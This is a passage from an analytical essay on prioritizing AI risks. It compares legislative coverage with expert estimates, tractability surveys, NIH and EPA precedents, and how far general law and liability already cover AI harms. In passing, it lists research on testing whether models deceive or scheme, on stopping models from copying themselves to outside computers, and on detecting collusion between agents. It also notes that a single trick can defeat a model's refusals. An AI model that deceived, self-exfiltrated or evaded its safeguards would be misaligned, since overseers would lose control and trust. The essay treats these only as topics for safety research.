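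Power centralization is the only one of the five most severe risks that is also among the five least mentioned. It has less than a quarter as many mentions per percentage point as weapons, and about a thirteenth as many as competitive dynamics. The difference from weapons remains despite the uncertainty in the experts' estimates, since power centralization would have 1.7 mentions per point at the lower end of its interval, 12.1%, and weapons would have 4.1 at the upper end of theirs. If Hung and colleagues did swap the counts for weapons and fraud, the correct count for weapons is 160, and the difference is larger.

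This makes power centralization a good candidate for closer study, because low importance doesn't easily explain its low count. The count could still be low because legislators can do little about the risk or because competition law already addresses it.

A similar comparison could cover more than legislation. According to MIT Sloan, the Delphi team next plans to examine public documents from AI developers and large companies to see whether their responses are proportionate to the experts' concern.

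Extending the table to all 24 risks would mostly reproduce the ranking by coverage. The probabilities of catastrophe differ by a little more than a factor of four, while the mention counts differ by a factor of 37 even excluding AI welfare. The expert estimates could therefore change the order mainly among risks with similar counts, where they are often too imprecise to help. For example, misalignment and environmental harm have 38 mentions each. In the scenario with mitigations, experts put the probability of catastrophe at 9% for misalignment and 12% for environmental harm, but only 34 people claimed knowledge of environmental harm.

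## How can a gap analysis take tractability into account?

To take tractability into account, a gap analysis needs an estimate of how much each uncovered risk would shrink with extra effort. Few people have collected such estimates. Saeri and colleagues did not ask their 272 experts which measures would work or how tractable each risk is. They list this as a limitation and suggest a separate Delphi study of mitigations.

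The comparison of business as usual with a scenario of pragmatic, cost-effective mitigations may serve as a substitute for a direct measure of tractability. With mitigations, mean severity fell for all 24 risks, by 0.36 to 0.53 points on the five-point scale. The probability of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities fell from 21.5% to 12%, but this doesn't by itself show that the risk is unusually tractable.

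Saeri and colleagues give three possible explanations for the larger falls among the more severe risks, but their data cannot distinguish between them. Experts may think these risks are easier to reduce, or they may know of mitigations already under way. The falls may also be larger because a risk that starts at 21.5% has further to fall than one that starts at 10%.

Looking at the share of the risk removed deals with some of the third problem, and it changes the order.

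| Risk subdomain | Business as usual | With mitigations | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | 58% |
| AI possessing dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 44% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 21.0% | 12% | 43% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% | 11% | 39% |

Even these shares don't measure tractability, because the scenario doesn't specify how much effort anyone makes. Saeri and colleagues kept the description short to avoid anchoring the answers to a figure such as a percentage of GDP, and they accept that experts may have imagined different policies. Suppose the experts pictured twice the present effort on dangerous capabilities and ten times as much on competitive dynamics as at present. If returns are logarithmic, each doubling of effort would then remove 44% of the first risk and only about 17% of the second.

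### What \$10 million could achieve

A survey by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, does specify an amount. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, listed 105 technical areas of research on AI reliability and security and invited 515 researchers to rate the areas they knew. Only 53 did. On a scale from 1 to 5, they indicated how far they agreed with two statements about each area:

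- **Importance:** solving the area's core challenges and putting the solutions into practice would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, defined as more than 100 deaths or \$10 billion in economic impact.
- **Tractability:** an extra \$10 million or so, targeted at the area over the next two years, would bring significant and measurable progress on its challenges.

O'Brien and colleagues multiply the two averages to get an area's "promise", which can be at most 25. The table shows the top five areas and the two highest-ranked areas on multi-agent systems, with the number of raters in brackets.

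| Rank | Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| 2 | Testing for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| 3 | Testing whether models can deceive, scheme, persuade people or understand their own situation | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
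| 4 | Automated tools that track what AI agents do | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| 5 | Testing for cyberattack abilities | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |
| 7 | Measuring how AI agents behave towards one another | 4.43 (7) | 4.14 (7) | 18.35 |
| 8 | Securing systems made up of several agents | 4.57 (7) | 4.00 (6) | 18.29 |

With so few raters, the exact ranks mean little. If one of the three people who gave the top area a 5 for importance had given it a 4, the area would have ranked third.

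The results for multi-agent research are more useful for a gap analysis because federal documents rarely mention multi-agent risks. All six multi-agent research areas rank between 7th and 18th of the 76 areas that received enough ratings, with tractability scores from 3.80 to 4.25. This is some evidence against the idea that these risks get little coverage because little can be done about them. But the six scores probably amount to a single result, since respondents chose broad categories and then rated the areas within them, so mostly the same few people probably rated all six. O'Brien and colleagues recruited respondents mainly by inviting people who had published in each area, and because the survey was anonymous, they cannot check whether respondents favored their own field.

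The fixed sum of \$10 million also gives "tractability" a different meaning from the one in the ITN formula, where it refers to the progress made from a proportional increase in effort. An extra \$10 million triples the budget of a field that has \$5 million, but adds only 2% to a field that has \$500 million. If the two fields were equally tractable in the formula's sense and returns were logarithmic, the grant would achieve about 55 times as much in the smaller one. Raters who took this into account have already given neglected areas a higher score. An analyst who then raised an area's priority because few documents mention it would count its neglect twice.

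The survey has no usable data on tractability for most of the least-covered risks. Its list included methods for reducing the concentration of power in AI, but too few people rated them for O'Brien and colleagues to report a score. Every area under fairness, privacy and ethics also had too few ratings. The missing score for power centralization is unfortunate because that risk is a good candidate for closer study.

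O'Brien and colleagues also identify areas that experts considered important but not tractable with \$10 million over two years. Their summary gives the number of these areas as eight, but their table lists nine. Six of the nine concern security, including access controls for models (importance 4.75, tractability 2.75), the integrity of hardware and software supply chains (4.57 and 3.00) and preventing models from copying themselves to outside computers (4.00 and 2.75). The other three concern understanding how models reason, finding out what they know, and training them with the help of weaker models.

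On average, the raters were unsure whether \$10 million would help. A score of 3 means "neutral", and only two of the nine areas average below 3, so "not tractable" is too strong a description of these scores.

### Important projects and cost-effective projects

A newer agenda includes the difficulty of each project in its ranking. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, a collaboration led by the security company Irregular and the research institute RAND, scored 68 possible projects. Fourteen workshop participants rated importance, seven other experts rated the effort each project would take, and two researchers searched for existing work. The results went into a formula much like the ITN framework:

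$$\text{cost-effectiveness} = \frac{\text{average importance}}{\text{average effort} \times (\text{existing efforts} + 1)}$$

Adding 1 avoids dividing by zero when nobody has started a project. But the formula treats a small research team and a large government program as equal, provided both are big enough to count as an existing effort.

Only one project, protocols for assessing and auditing the security of AI companies and systems, ranked in the top ten for both importance and cost-effectiveness. The published lists share two entries because Gekker and colleagues merged some similar projects and moved others up to fill the empty places. The next table shows how much the two scores can differ.

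| Project | Importance | Cost-effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| National strategy to deter theft and sabotage of AI systems | 46.89 | 0.18 |
| Confidential computing, which protects models inside secure hardware while they run | 42.73 | 0.02 |
| Protocols for security assessments and audits | 36.83 | 1.74 |
| Public hub of AI security guidance and training materials | 8.75 | 2.29 |

Confidential computing ranks fourth on importance but has the lowest cost-effectiveness of any project on either list. The public hub is about a fifth as important as confidential computing but over a hundred times as cost-effective.

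A project can have low cost-effectiveness without being intractable. Dividing importance by cost-effectiveness gives the denominator of the formula, which is about 4 for the hub and roughly 2,000 for confidential computing. The published tables don't separate this number into effort and existing work, so they don't show whether confidential computing scores badly because it is hard, because many teams are already working on it, or both.

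The hub's first place also depends on one person's rating. Gekker and colleagues convert importance ratings of 1 to 5 into scores of −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, so one 5 counts as much as ten 4s. The hub's average and standard deviation imply that twelve people rated it and exactly one gave it a 5. If that person had chosen 4, the hub's cost-effectiveness would have been about 0.33, too low for the top ten but still well above that of confidential computing.

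Gekker and colleagues also disclose a conflict of interest. Irregular sells red-teaming (simulated attacks used to find weaknesses) and security audits, and its researchers helped design the method. Audit protocols and specifications for red-teaming ranked second and third on cost-effectiveness. RAND's independent reviewers knew about the conflict and looked for its influence, but it is still a reason to rely more on the general contrast between the lists than on any one project's rank.

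### Intractable for whom, and by when?

To judge whether a risk is tractable, a gap analysis has to assume who will work on it, with what budget and for how long. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that governments fund the areas where \$10 million would make little difference, through coordinated programs lasting two to five years. If an area scores too low for a small foundation to fund, that could be a reason for a government to step in.

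Research on secure hardware, like a first AI statute, may need a large initial investment before it reduces risk at all. Such research can therefore be a poor choice for a foundation but the best choice for a government, even when the two agree on all the facts.

Some tasks also require authority that funding cannot provide. The project with the highest importance score in Gekker and colleagues' agenda is a national deterrence strategy, which might include a commitment to sanction a country that steals a model. A foundation could fund a study of this strategy, but only a government could adopt it. According to Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* (2026), the most important priorities tend to need large institutions, governments or deep technical research, and no single actor can take on all of them.

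When a gap is in federal documents, analysts therefore need to estimate what Congress or a federal agency could achieve. Doubts about what a two-year research grant could achieve are poor evidence that Congress was right not to act on a risk.

### Does low tractability justify leaving a risk alone?

Low tractability can justify inaction, because effort that barely reduces a risk does little good, however large the risk is. But it does so only if the actor has considered its best option for reducing the risk and has a better use for the money. Saeri and colleagues point out that a catastrophic risk with no effective mitigation might call for a different approach, such as restricting deployment, pausing development of the most advanced systems or helping society adapt. For example, if nobody could make a certain kind of AI agent safe, a regulator could still keep it out of the electricity grid.

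People who want more work on neglected risks often reply that untried problems look harder than they are, because we judge them by the methods we know and nobody has searched for better ones. The mistake can also persist, because a problem thought to be hopeless attracts little of the work that might show otherwise. Multi-agent risks give this reply some support. Hung and colleagues suggested that novelty and technical difficulty might explain the thin federal coverage, yet researchers who rated the field thought \$10 million would bring real progress.

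But untried problems can also look easier than they are, because nobody has yet run into the obstacles. I don't know of a general reason to expect one error more often than the other.

 The reply is a better reason to be uncertain about an untried problem than to raise its estimated tractability.

That uncertainty can be large even among specialists. Twelve of O'Brien and colleagues' respondents rated the tractability of building AI systems whose safety can be formally verified. Their ratings averaged 3.33, close to neutral, but had a variance of 2.97. An even split between 1s and 5s would have produced a variance of about 4.4, so many of the twelve must have disagreed strongly. In contrast, sixteen people's ratings of research on detecting hidden abilities in models had a variance of only 0.20.

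When the disagreement is this wide, cheap research may settle whether a problem is tractable. Suppose a \$10 million program against some risk has a 10% chance of avoiding \$200 million of harm and would otherwise achieve nothing. Its expected benefit is \$20 million, or \$2 per dollar, so it is a bad choice if other projects return \$5 per dollar. But suppose a \$300,000 study could show in advance whether the program would work. If it would, the funder gains \$200 million instead of the \$50 million available elsewhere, a difference of \$150 million. At a 10% chance of success, the study is therefore worth \$15 million on average, while the same \$300,000 would return \$1.5 million in other projects. The study is worth its cost as long as the program's chance of success is above 1%.

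The forum post *the ai infrastructure security shortlist* makes a similar case for problems its author considers important but not necessarily easy. It recommends breaking them down and researching what is feasible. It also describes how to divide the work: policy researchers propose solutions, and technical organizations then make them usable.

This second reply is stronger, but it depends on a study that is both cheap and informative. A laboratory can run a small test of a method for detecting collusion between AI agents. It is much harder to find out cheaply whether twenty governments would keep an agreement to limit the power of AI companies, because the only convincing test may be to negotiate one. If several competent studies have already failed to find a workable measure, another is less likely to be worth funding. Low tractability is then a good reason to wait, at least until the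 technology or the politics changes.

### Research is not regulation

A legislator can learn little from these rankings about whether a law would help. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately left out governance and policy. Gekker and colleagues include some government measures, but only for AI security, which is already the most-mentioned risk in the federal documents. Strong prospects for multi-agent research don't show that a statute on multi-agent risks would achieve anything now. Legislators might even do better to wait for the research, so that they know which tests to require.

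Other studies come closer to the choices policymakers face. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) surveyed 76 experts on how well 27 measures would work against four kinds of risk, including disruption of critical sectors and harm to democratic processes. The experts could also mark a measure as technically infeasible. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure Artificial Intelligence Development* (Dettman, Lathrop and colleagues, 2025) prioritizes seven strategies against the use of AI to create biological threats.

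The 76 experts judged a wide range of measures to be both effective and feasible, which is encouraging but doesn't help much in choosing among them. A technically feasible measure can also be too expensive or fail to pass a legislature. To judge how tractable power centralization is for Congress, someone would have to ask about a particular measure. For example, they could ask how much of the risk stricter merger review for AI companies would remove over five years, and at what cost.

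## What happened when health and environmental agencies compared attention with burden?

Health researchers and environmental officials in the United States compared attention with harm long before anyone counted AI laws. Both groups found large mismatches and then had to argue about what a mismatch proves. The health researchers had much better data than anyone has for AI, but they still couldn't produce a stable list of neglected diseases.

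### Research money and disease burden

Gross, Anderson and Powe (1999) compared 1996 spending on 29 common diseases by the U.S. National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of medical research, with six measures of disease burden. The most informative measure was the disability-adjusted life year (DALY), one year of healthy life lost to early death or disability. Gillum, Gouveia and colleagues (2011) repeated the comparison for 2006 in *NIH Disease Funding Levels and Burden of Disease*. The table shows how much of the variation in funding each measure explains.

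| Measure of burden | 1996 funding | 2006 funding |
|---|---|---|
| New cases a year | None | None |
| People living with the disease | None | 6% |
| Days in hospital | None | 15% |
| Deaths | A little | 8% |
| Years of life lost | A little | 12% |
| DALYs | 39% | 33% |

In 1996, AIDS received \$1.7 billion more (in 2006 dollars) than the NIH usually spent on a disease with that many DALYs, and in 2006 it received \$2.5 billion more. Breast cancer, diabetes and dementia had the next largest excesses in 1996. Depression was the most underfunded disease in both years. Its shortfall was \$719 million in 2006, when injuries and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lung condition, had the next largest shortfalls.

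Depression looks underfunded on some measures, but *Funding Priorities Under Scrutiny* (Bioprocess Online, 1999) reported that it seems well funded if one counts deaths. In the 2006 data, depression received \$335 million and ischemic heart disease \$398 million. Heart disease killed about 531,000 people and depression about 1,000, so depression received several hundred times as much per death. Per DALY, it received a little over half as much as heart disease.

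The word "underfunded" also needs care, because the benchmark is the NIH's own spending pattern. In 2006, a disease with twice the DALYs of another received only 37% more money on average. Based on that pattern, depression should have had about \$1.05 billion. If the NIH had divided the \$11.9 billion it spent on the 29 diseases in proportion to DALYs, depression would have received almost \$2 billion. If returns are logarithmic and the diseases are equally tractable, the published shortfall would be less than half the real one.

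Gillum and colleagues tried two other models for 2006. One added the income of disease charities, and the other made funding proportional to DALYs after adjusting for hospital use and charges. Across the three models, 8 of the 29 diseases switch between overfunded and underfunded. Dementia, for example, goes from \$18 million too much to \$524 million too little. But AIDS and diabetes are overfunded in all three models, and depression, injuries and lung disease are underfunded in all three, so those are the five results I would trust.

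*The persistence of very low correlations between NIH research funding and disease* (Carter and Gevorkian, 2024) seems to be the most recent repeat of this comparison across many diseases, covering 27 with data up to 2019. Even without HIV/AIDS, which has a huge budget and a small burden, none of the five measures explained more than about 5% of the variation in 2019 funding.

In *Allocation of National Institutes of Health Funding by Disease Category* (2021), Ballreich, Gross and colleagues found that DALYs explained 29% of funding in the same year. Their team included all three researchers who wrote the 1999 study. They studied 46 diseases, but much of the difference from Carter and Gevorkian's result probably comes from the scale. Carter and Gevorkian compared raw percentages, while Ballreich's team took logarithms, which stop a few very large budgets from dominating the result.

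For skin diseases, *Identifying Over- and Underfunded Diseases by Comparing National Institutes of Health Funding* reports a correlation of 0.32 between burden in 2021 and funding in 2021–22, so burden explains about 10% of the variation in funding.

### The reply that some diseases are riper for research

Some members of Congress had wanted funding to follow burden more closely since the mid-1990s. In *Scientific Opportunities and Public Needs* (1998), the Institute of Medicine answered that health problems are "not equally ripe for research advances". It advised the NIH to make better use of data on burden while keeping its other criteria: research quality, potential for scientific progress, a diverse portfolio, and support for trained people and equipment. The report's chapter *Criteria for Priority Setting* quotes the NIH's view that extra money for a disease is wasted if there are no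 promising leads and too few qualified researchers.

This is the tractability argument, and it is correct in principle. Harold Varmus, then director of the NIH, gave other reasons why diseases with similar burdens could differ tenfold in funding. He said that DALYs have flaws, that the NIH's institutes classified their spending inconsistently, and that drug companies or other agencies already paid for some of the research.

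It is less clear that scientific opportunity explains the actual budget. Ballreich and colleagues found that a disease's funding in 2008 explained 88% of the variation in 2019 funding. Adding burden and health-care spending raised this only to 89%. If opportunity were the main reason for the funding pattern, the same diseases would have had to remain the most promising for eleven years, which the researchers find hard to believe.

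Changes in burden made little difference to funding either. Drug use disorders grew from 3.5% to 5.5% of all DALYs, but their funding rose by only 25% after inflation. Funding for Alzheimer's disease and other dementias rose by 352% while their share of DALYs hardly changed. Carter and Gevorkian attribute that increase to a political decision in 2016.

The NIH's condition about qualified researchers also creates a problem for fields that have never had money, because they will have few such researchers, and a funder that waits for more may keep the number low.

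### A score that combines burden and opportunity

The Child Health and Nutrition Research Initiative (CHNRI) developed a method for considering both. According to *Setting health research priorities using the CHNRI method*, a panel of 15 experts designed it over 12 meetings between 2005 and 2007. It ranks research questions, such as whether a treatment for newborns works in rural clinics, instead of whole diseases.

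*Prioritizing research for integrated implementation of early childhood development* lists five criteria. Answerability is whether an ethical study could settle the question. Effectiveness is whether the result would lead to a treatment that works, and deliverability is whether health services could provide it. Impact is the share of the disease burden the treatment could remove, and equity is about who would benefit.

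Technical experts answer several questions under each criterion. As *Setting Research Priorities to Reduce Almost One Million Deaths from Birth Asphyxia* explains, a yes counts as 1, a no as 0 and "undecided" as 0.5, and experts leave a question blank if they don't know enough. Other stakeholders then decide how much weight, $w_c$, each criterion $c$ should have:

$$s_c = \frac{\text{sum of answers}}{\text{number of answers}}, \qquad \text{priority} = \frac{\sum_c w_c s_c}{\sum_c w_c}$$

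In this invented example, question G concerns a large burden but is hard to answer, and question H is the reverse.

| | Answerability | Effectiveness | Deliverability | Impact | Equity | Priority, equal weights | Priority, impact weighted triple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question G | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Question H | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.61 |

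The experts' answers are the same in the last two columns, so the ranking reverses only because of the stakeholders' weights, and anyone can see this. *Research Priorities to Improve the Management of Acute Malnutrition in Infants* presents this transparency as an improvement on searching the literature for gaps or comparing disease burdens.

An obvious weakness of the method is that it averages its criteria, whereas the ITN framework multiplies its factors. With equal weights, a question that no study could answer can still score 0.8 if it does perfectly on everything else. CHNRI's five criteria also don't include how much work others are already doing. One scoring question under answerability is how far current knowledge is from the goal, so a subject can lose points because it has barely been studied. *Improving equity in respiratory disease outcomes in Africa using data-driven tools*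 describes the final score as the scorers' "collective optimism" about an idea, which is useful to a funder but doesn't measure neglect.

### EPA staff rank 31 problems

The U.S. Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had no equivalent of the DALY. For *Unfinished Business* (1987), it asked its own managers and technical staff to rank 31 environmental problems by risk. Separate reports covered cancer, other health effects, ecological damage and harm to welfare.

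The cancer group used only estimates that EPA offices had already made for particular regulations. It sorted the problems into five categories by consensus and ranked them within each category. The estimates were very uneven, as the table shows.

| Problem | Cancer rank | Estimated cancers a year | What the estimate covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers' exposure to chemicals | 1 (tied) | About 250 | 4 substances out of more than 20,000 |
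| Indoor radon | 1 (tied) | 5,000–20,000 | Radon in homes |
| Other indoor air pollution | 4 (tied) | 3,500–6,500 | Mostly tobacco smoke |
| Consumers' exposure to chemicals | 4 (tied) | 100–135 | 4 chemicals out of about 10,000 |
| Inactive hazardous waste sites | 8 | Just over 1,000 | 6 chemicals, extrapolated from 35 sites to about 25,000 |

The group gave workers' exposure to chemicals the same rank as radon because it believed that the thousands of unstudied substances mattered. This was a judgment, though probably a sensible one. Several members worried that numbered ranks would suggest "a false degree of accuracy". The group kept the numbers but presented them within the five broad categories.

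The EPA's programs did not match the ranking. According to the newsletter Rachel's Hazardous Waste News, the report found that they followed public opinion more closely than risk. Polls showed high concern about chemical waste and low concern about indoor air pollution. GAO, the audit office of Congress, also noted that hazardous waste sites, which EPA officials considered a relatively low risk, received far more money and attention than indoor air pollution and pesticides.

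As with depression, the mismatch depends on the kind of harm. Inactive waste sites ranked eighth for cancer risk among the 26 problems given a numbered rank, which is not low. Global warming was in the bottom category because it doesn't cause cancer.

The newsletter also repeats the report's warning that some problems may be low risk because of the EPA's own work. For example, if chemical plants have few accidents because inspectors visit every year, the inspections look wasteful because the remaining risk is small and the effort large. But accidents might well rise if the agency moved the inspectors elsewhere. The cancer group said its ranking was not a list of priorities for regulation. The group had not considered how far regulation could reduce each risk, at what cost, or whether the EPA had the legal authority to act.

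### What changed, and what the ranking left out

William Reilly, who later headed the EPA, asked its scientific advisers to review the ranking, and the EPA Science Advisory Board published *Reducing Risk* in 1990. EPA Journal (1991) reports that Reilly used the review's release to start a national debate on whether comparisons of risk should guide environmental policy. Konisky's *Comparative Risk Projects* describes how federal, state and city governments adopted the method. LSU Law notes that the 1987 report later became a "cudgel" for people who wanted a cost-benefit analysis of every environmental protection.

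The EPA had limited room to act on the ranking. GAO points out that the EPA's authority comes from about a dozen separate statutes, each with its own standards, which leave it little freedom to move effort from one problem to another.

Critics of expert rankings object that the public cares about more than the number of people harmed. It may matter whether people chose the risk, who profits from it, and whether a few people bear most of it. The cancer group ranked problems by total cases but partly conceded this point, accepting that a very high risk to a few people can be unacceptable even if it causes few cases. For example, if 1,000 workers each have a 1 in 100 chance of getting cancer, about 10 of them will. If 100 million people each have a 1 in 1 million chance, about 100 will. Ranking by total cases puts the risk to the larger population first, but many reasonable people would start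 with the workers.

But some public concern comes from alarming news or not knowing the risk estimates, rather than from values. EPA Journal (1987) asked journalists and journalism professors whether reports on dioxin and the pesticide EDB had informed the public or inflamed it. One way to separate values from mistakes is to show people the estimates and see whether their priorities change. If they still want the waste site cleaned up first, the experts have no technical grounds for overruling them.

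CHNRI handles this better than the EPA did because experts judge the facts and a wider group sets the weights. *Setting health research priorities using the CHNRI method* lists public opinion among the criteria a project can adopt.

### Measured burden and judged severity

DALYs involve some judgment too, since someone has to decide how bad each disability is and use models to fill in missing data. But they start from death certificates and estimates of how many people fall ill. For most AI risks, nobody has a comparable count, and much of the harm that worries experts hasn't happened. The severity ratings that Saeri and colleagues collected are therefore closer to the EPA's ranking than to the NIH comparisons, and broad categories would suit them better than ranks from 1 to 24.

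Checking a mismatch between attention and burden against several measures also works for AI risks. Power centralization passes this check, but less convincingly than depression did, because its high rankings for severity and concern come from the same 272 experts.

Inertia is probably an even bigger problem for document counts than for budgets, because the NIH can at least cut a budget. Checking whether new documents respond to new evidence would be more informative. The same check could test the claim that legislators ignore a risk because nothing can be done about it. If that is the reason, they should start writing about the risk soon after someone finds a measure that works.

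Effort is also harder to compare for AI. The NIH's figures for spending on each disease were imperfect, partly because one grant could count towards several diseases, but they were in dollars. The Institute of Medicine still wanted the NIH to find out what companies, foundations, other agencies and other countries were spending on health research, to see where the real gaps were. No one seems to have done this for the 24 AI risk subdomains.

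## When do general laws and safeguards already handle a risk?

Much of the protection against AI risks comes from laws that never mention AI, so a gap analysis based on AI-specific documents misses it. AGORA typically leaves out general laws. Hung and colleagues acknowledge that in some sectors these laws may already address the relevant AI risks and so reduce the need for new laws. Legislators may also keep an AI bill short to avoid overlapping with an existing rule.

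Leaving out general law makes gaps look larger than they are and, as the example of risks A and B showed, can change which risk appears to need the most effort. A count of AI-specific documents would stay the same even if a legislature repealed every general law that protects people against a risk.

The distortion may be smaller at the bottom of the federal ranking. Hung and colleagues note that risks which fit established regulatory categories, such as privacy and system security, tend to get more AI-specific coverage, while multi-agent risks have no such category to fit. If lawmakers mostly write AI provisions where older law gives them a model, the risks with the fewest AI-specific documents will often have little general law covering them too. Hung and colleagues leave the comparison with general law to future research.

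### The case for relying on general mechanisms

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out that governments already regulate most high-risk sectors heavily, with rules that apply whether or not a firm uses AI. They think people who call AI regulation a "wild west" give too much weight to rules about models and too little to rules about how people use them.

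Rules about how AI is used also leave decisions to regulators who know their sector. An insurer might use AI to reject claims or to turn scanned forms into text. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that risk can vary far more between such tasks than between whole sectors, so a law that labels all of insurance "high-risk" may treat a trivial use like a dangerous one. An insurance supervisor can tell these uses apart, while the developer of a general-purpose model can't foresee every setting where customers will use it.

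The UK takes this approach in finance. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how financial firms treat their customers, was still refusing to add rules for AI in January 2026, as the law firm A&O Shearman's *Mills review* reports. The FCA argued that its existing rules focus on outcomes and already reduce many of the risks. One of these rules, the Consumer Duty, requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, as Linklaters' *FCA set deadline for giving UK firms more AI guidance* explains. A bank that replaces its call center with a chatbot still has that duty without any change to the rule.

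Liability law has a similar advantage because nobody needs to predict the harm. A company that expects to pay for any damage has a reason to look for cheap ways to prevent it, including ones no legislator has thought of.

Narayanan and Kapoor emphasize resilience most, meaning society's capacity to absorb harm and recover from it. Their main example is phishing, in which fraudulent emails trick people into giving away passwords. Email filters, browser warnings and secure operating systems stop these attacks whether a person or a model wrote the message. Similarly, controls on dangerous biological materials work against a terrorist whether they learned from a chatbot or a website.

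*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a later essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes automated tools that find software flaws on a scale no human can match. Anyone has been able to download these tools for years, yet they became central to defense, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems than attackers do. The adjustment to earlier internet attacks was rough, however, and for a while 15-year-olds could bring down major e-commerce sites.

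The AI risks that general laws and safeguards cover least may still be serious. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that if AI turns out to be a normal technology, job losses, inequality and concentration of power will matter far more than catastrophic accidents or misuse. A review of their work, published in the online legal scholarship journal Jotwell, argues that their case does not extend to laws against present harms such as deepfakes, labor displacement and environmental damage.

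### Safeguards inside the model

Developers can also reduce several risks at once by training a model to refuse harmful requests. This training may prevent some toxic content, deny help to scammers and make weapons research harder, but a gap analysis that counts documents would not include it.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this kind of training has reduced harmful and biased outputs and hinders casual misuse. But they consider it an inherently brittle defense, because whether a request is harmful often depends on facts the model doesn't have, such as whether a persuasive email will be used for marketing or for a scam.

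This objection is stronger for some risks than for others. Refusals should help more against weapons than against fraud, because hardly anyone has an innocent reason to ask how to make a nerve agent, whereas many people want a persuasive email for innocent reasons. However, a patient attacker can split a weapons project into harmless-looking questions.

A safeguard that covers many risks can fail for all of them at once. If one trick gets around a model's refusals on every topic, those refusals no longer protect against toxic content, fraud or weapons. Attackers can also switch to another model, and Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that publicly available capabilities trail the most advanced ones by a few months at most.

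### Where general mechanisms fall short

Resilience reduces a risk only once someone has funded it. Narayanan and Kapoor call the U.S. government's record on resilience "underwhelming" and say that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are under-defended. They blame veto points and procedure for slowing the federal government. For a hospital without a security team, their argument is a reason to spend more on defense, but it doesn't show that the risk is already under control.

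Regulators may also lack power over the company that could prevent the harm. The FCA can give orders to a bank, but the bank may depend on a model from an AI company that the FCA doesn't supervise. The UK's regime for such "critical third parties" applies once the Treasury designates a company. HFW's *AI in financial services* reports that in January 2026 a parliamentary committee was still urging the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers.

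Some harms are too diffuse for regulators or courts to trace. Narayanan and Kapoor note that when a vehicle fails, the cause is usually fairly clear and the maker's reputation suffers at once, whereas researchers still dispute whether social media feeds have contributed to particular social problems. They expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media. Even in transport, good safety law took a long time to develop. In the early decades of the car, people did not consider safety the manufacturer's responsibility.

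They also concede that regulation would be harder if AI were adopted too quickly for regulators to intervene in time. They had not seen such rapid adoption in consequential tasks, but that could change, so anyone who relies on this observation needs to keep checking it.

Liability has its own weakness. Kolt (2024) argues that companies building AI systems are unlikely to bear the social cost of the harm they cause, and that competition pushes them to spend too little on safety. A simple model shows how much compensation would be enough. Let $c$ be the annual cost of a safety measure, $h$ the expected harm it prevents, and $q$ the share of that harm for which victims manage to collect compensation. Society gains from the measure if $c < h$, but liability makes it worthwhile for the company only if

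$$c < qh$$

Suppose the measure costs \$2 million a year and prevents \$10 million of harm. The company will take it if victims recover more than 20% of their losses. They may well recover less if nobody can establish which company's model was involved, or if a million people each lose \$10, since few would sue over that amount.

Liability also deters very large harms too weakly, because a company can't pay out more than it owns. If a company worth \$5 billion runs an annual risk of 1 in 1,000 of causing \$100 billion in damage, the expected harm is \$100 million a year, but the company's own expected loss is only \$5 million. It would therefore turn down a \$10 million measure that halved the risk, even if it was certain to lose every lawsuit. Compulsory insurance could partly correct this if insurers would offer enough cover.

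### Five questions about a general mechanism

An analyst can ask five questions to test whether a law or safeguard already handles a risk. When several laws or safeguards apply, it makes sense to test them together, since one may work where another fails.

| Question | Evidence for a yes | Typical reason for a no |
|---|---|---|
| Does it reach the responsible actor? | A regulator or court has power over whoever could prevent the harm | The actor is anonymous, abroad or outside the regulated sector |
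| Does it cover the harm? | Courts or regulators have applied it to the same kind of harm | The rule protects firms from losses, but the public bears the harm |
| Does it act in time? | Checks come before use, or victims can recover fully afterwards | The harm is irreversible or spreads faster than cases proceed |
| Does it have a record of enforcement? | Recent cases led to penalties or changed what firms do | The regulator lacks the staff or the will to use the rule |
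| Does it leave a tolerable residual risk? | Independent estimates put the remaining harm low | The remaining harm is large, or nobody has estimated it |

A mechanism can do fairly well on each of the first four questions and still leave most of the risk in place. Suppose a law reaches the actors behind 90% of the harm, covers 90% of the harm they cause, could act in time for 80% of that, and the regulator enforces it in half of those cases. The share of harm it prevents is

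$$0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.32$$

The existing law, as currently enforced, prevents 32% of the harm. A new statute extending it to every kind of harm would raise that share to only 36%, whereas fully enforcing the existing law would raise it to 65%. Someone doing a gap analysis would count the new statute as progress but overlook extra inspectors hired to enforce the existing law.

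How much residual risk is tolerable depends partly on values. The answer also doesn't settle priority by itself, because tractability matters too.

### AI in finance

Finance is a useful case for the test because experts rated the sector highly vulnerable and few AI-specific documents mention it, but many older laws cover it. The test gives different results for scams against customers and for banks' own use of AI.

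Fraud law covers AI-assisted scams. The federal wire fraud statute, for example, applies to schemes to defraud that use electronic communications, whatever software wrote the messages. But scammers are often anonymous or abroad, and a prosecution usually starts after the money has gone. Hung and colleagues, citing a Pew Research Center survey, say that fraud and scams have become more common across the U.S. There might be even more fraud without the law, but the remaining risk is clearly not small. A new statute on AI fraud would do little about scammers whom prosecutors can't find. Faster freezes on suspicious payments, better filters or more investigators would probably help more.

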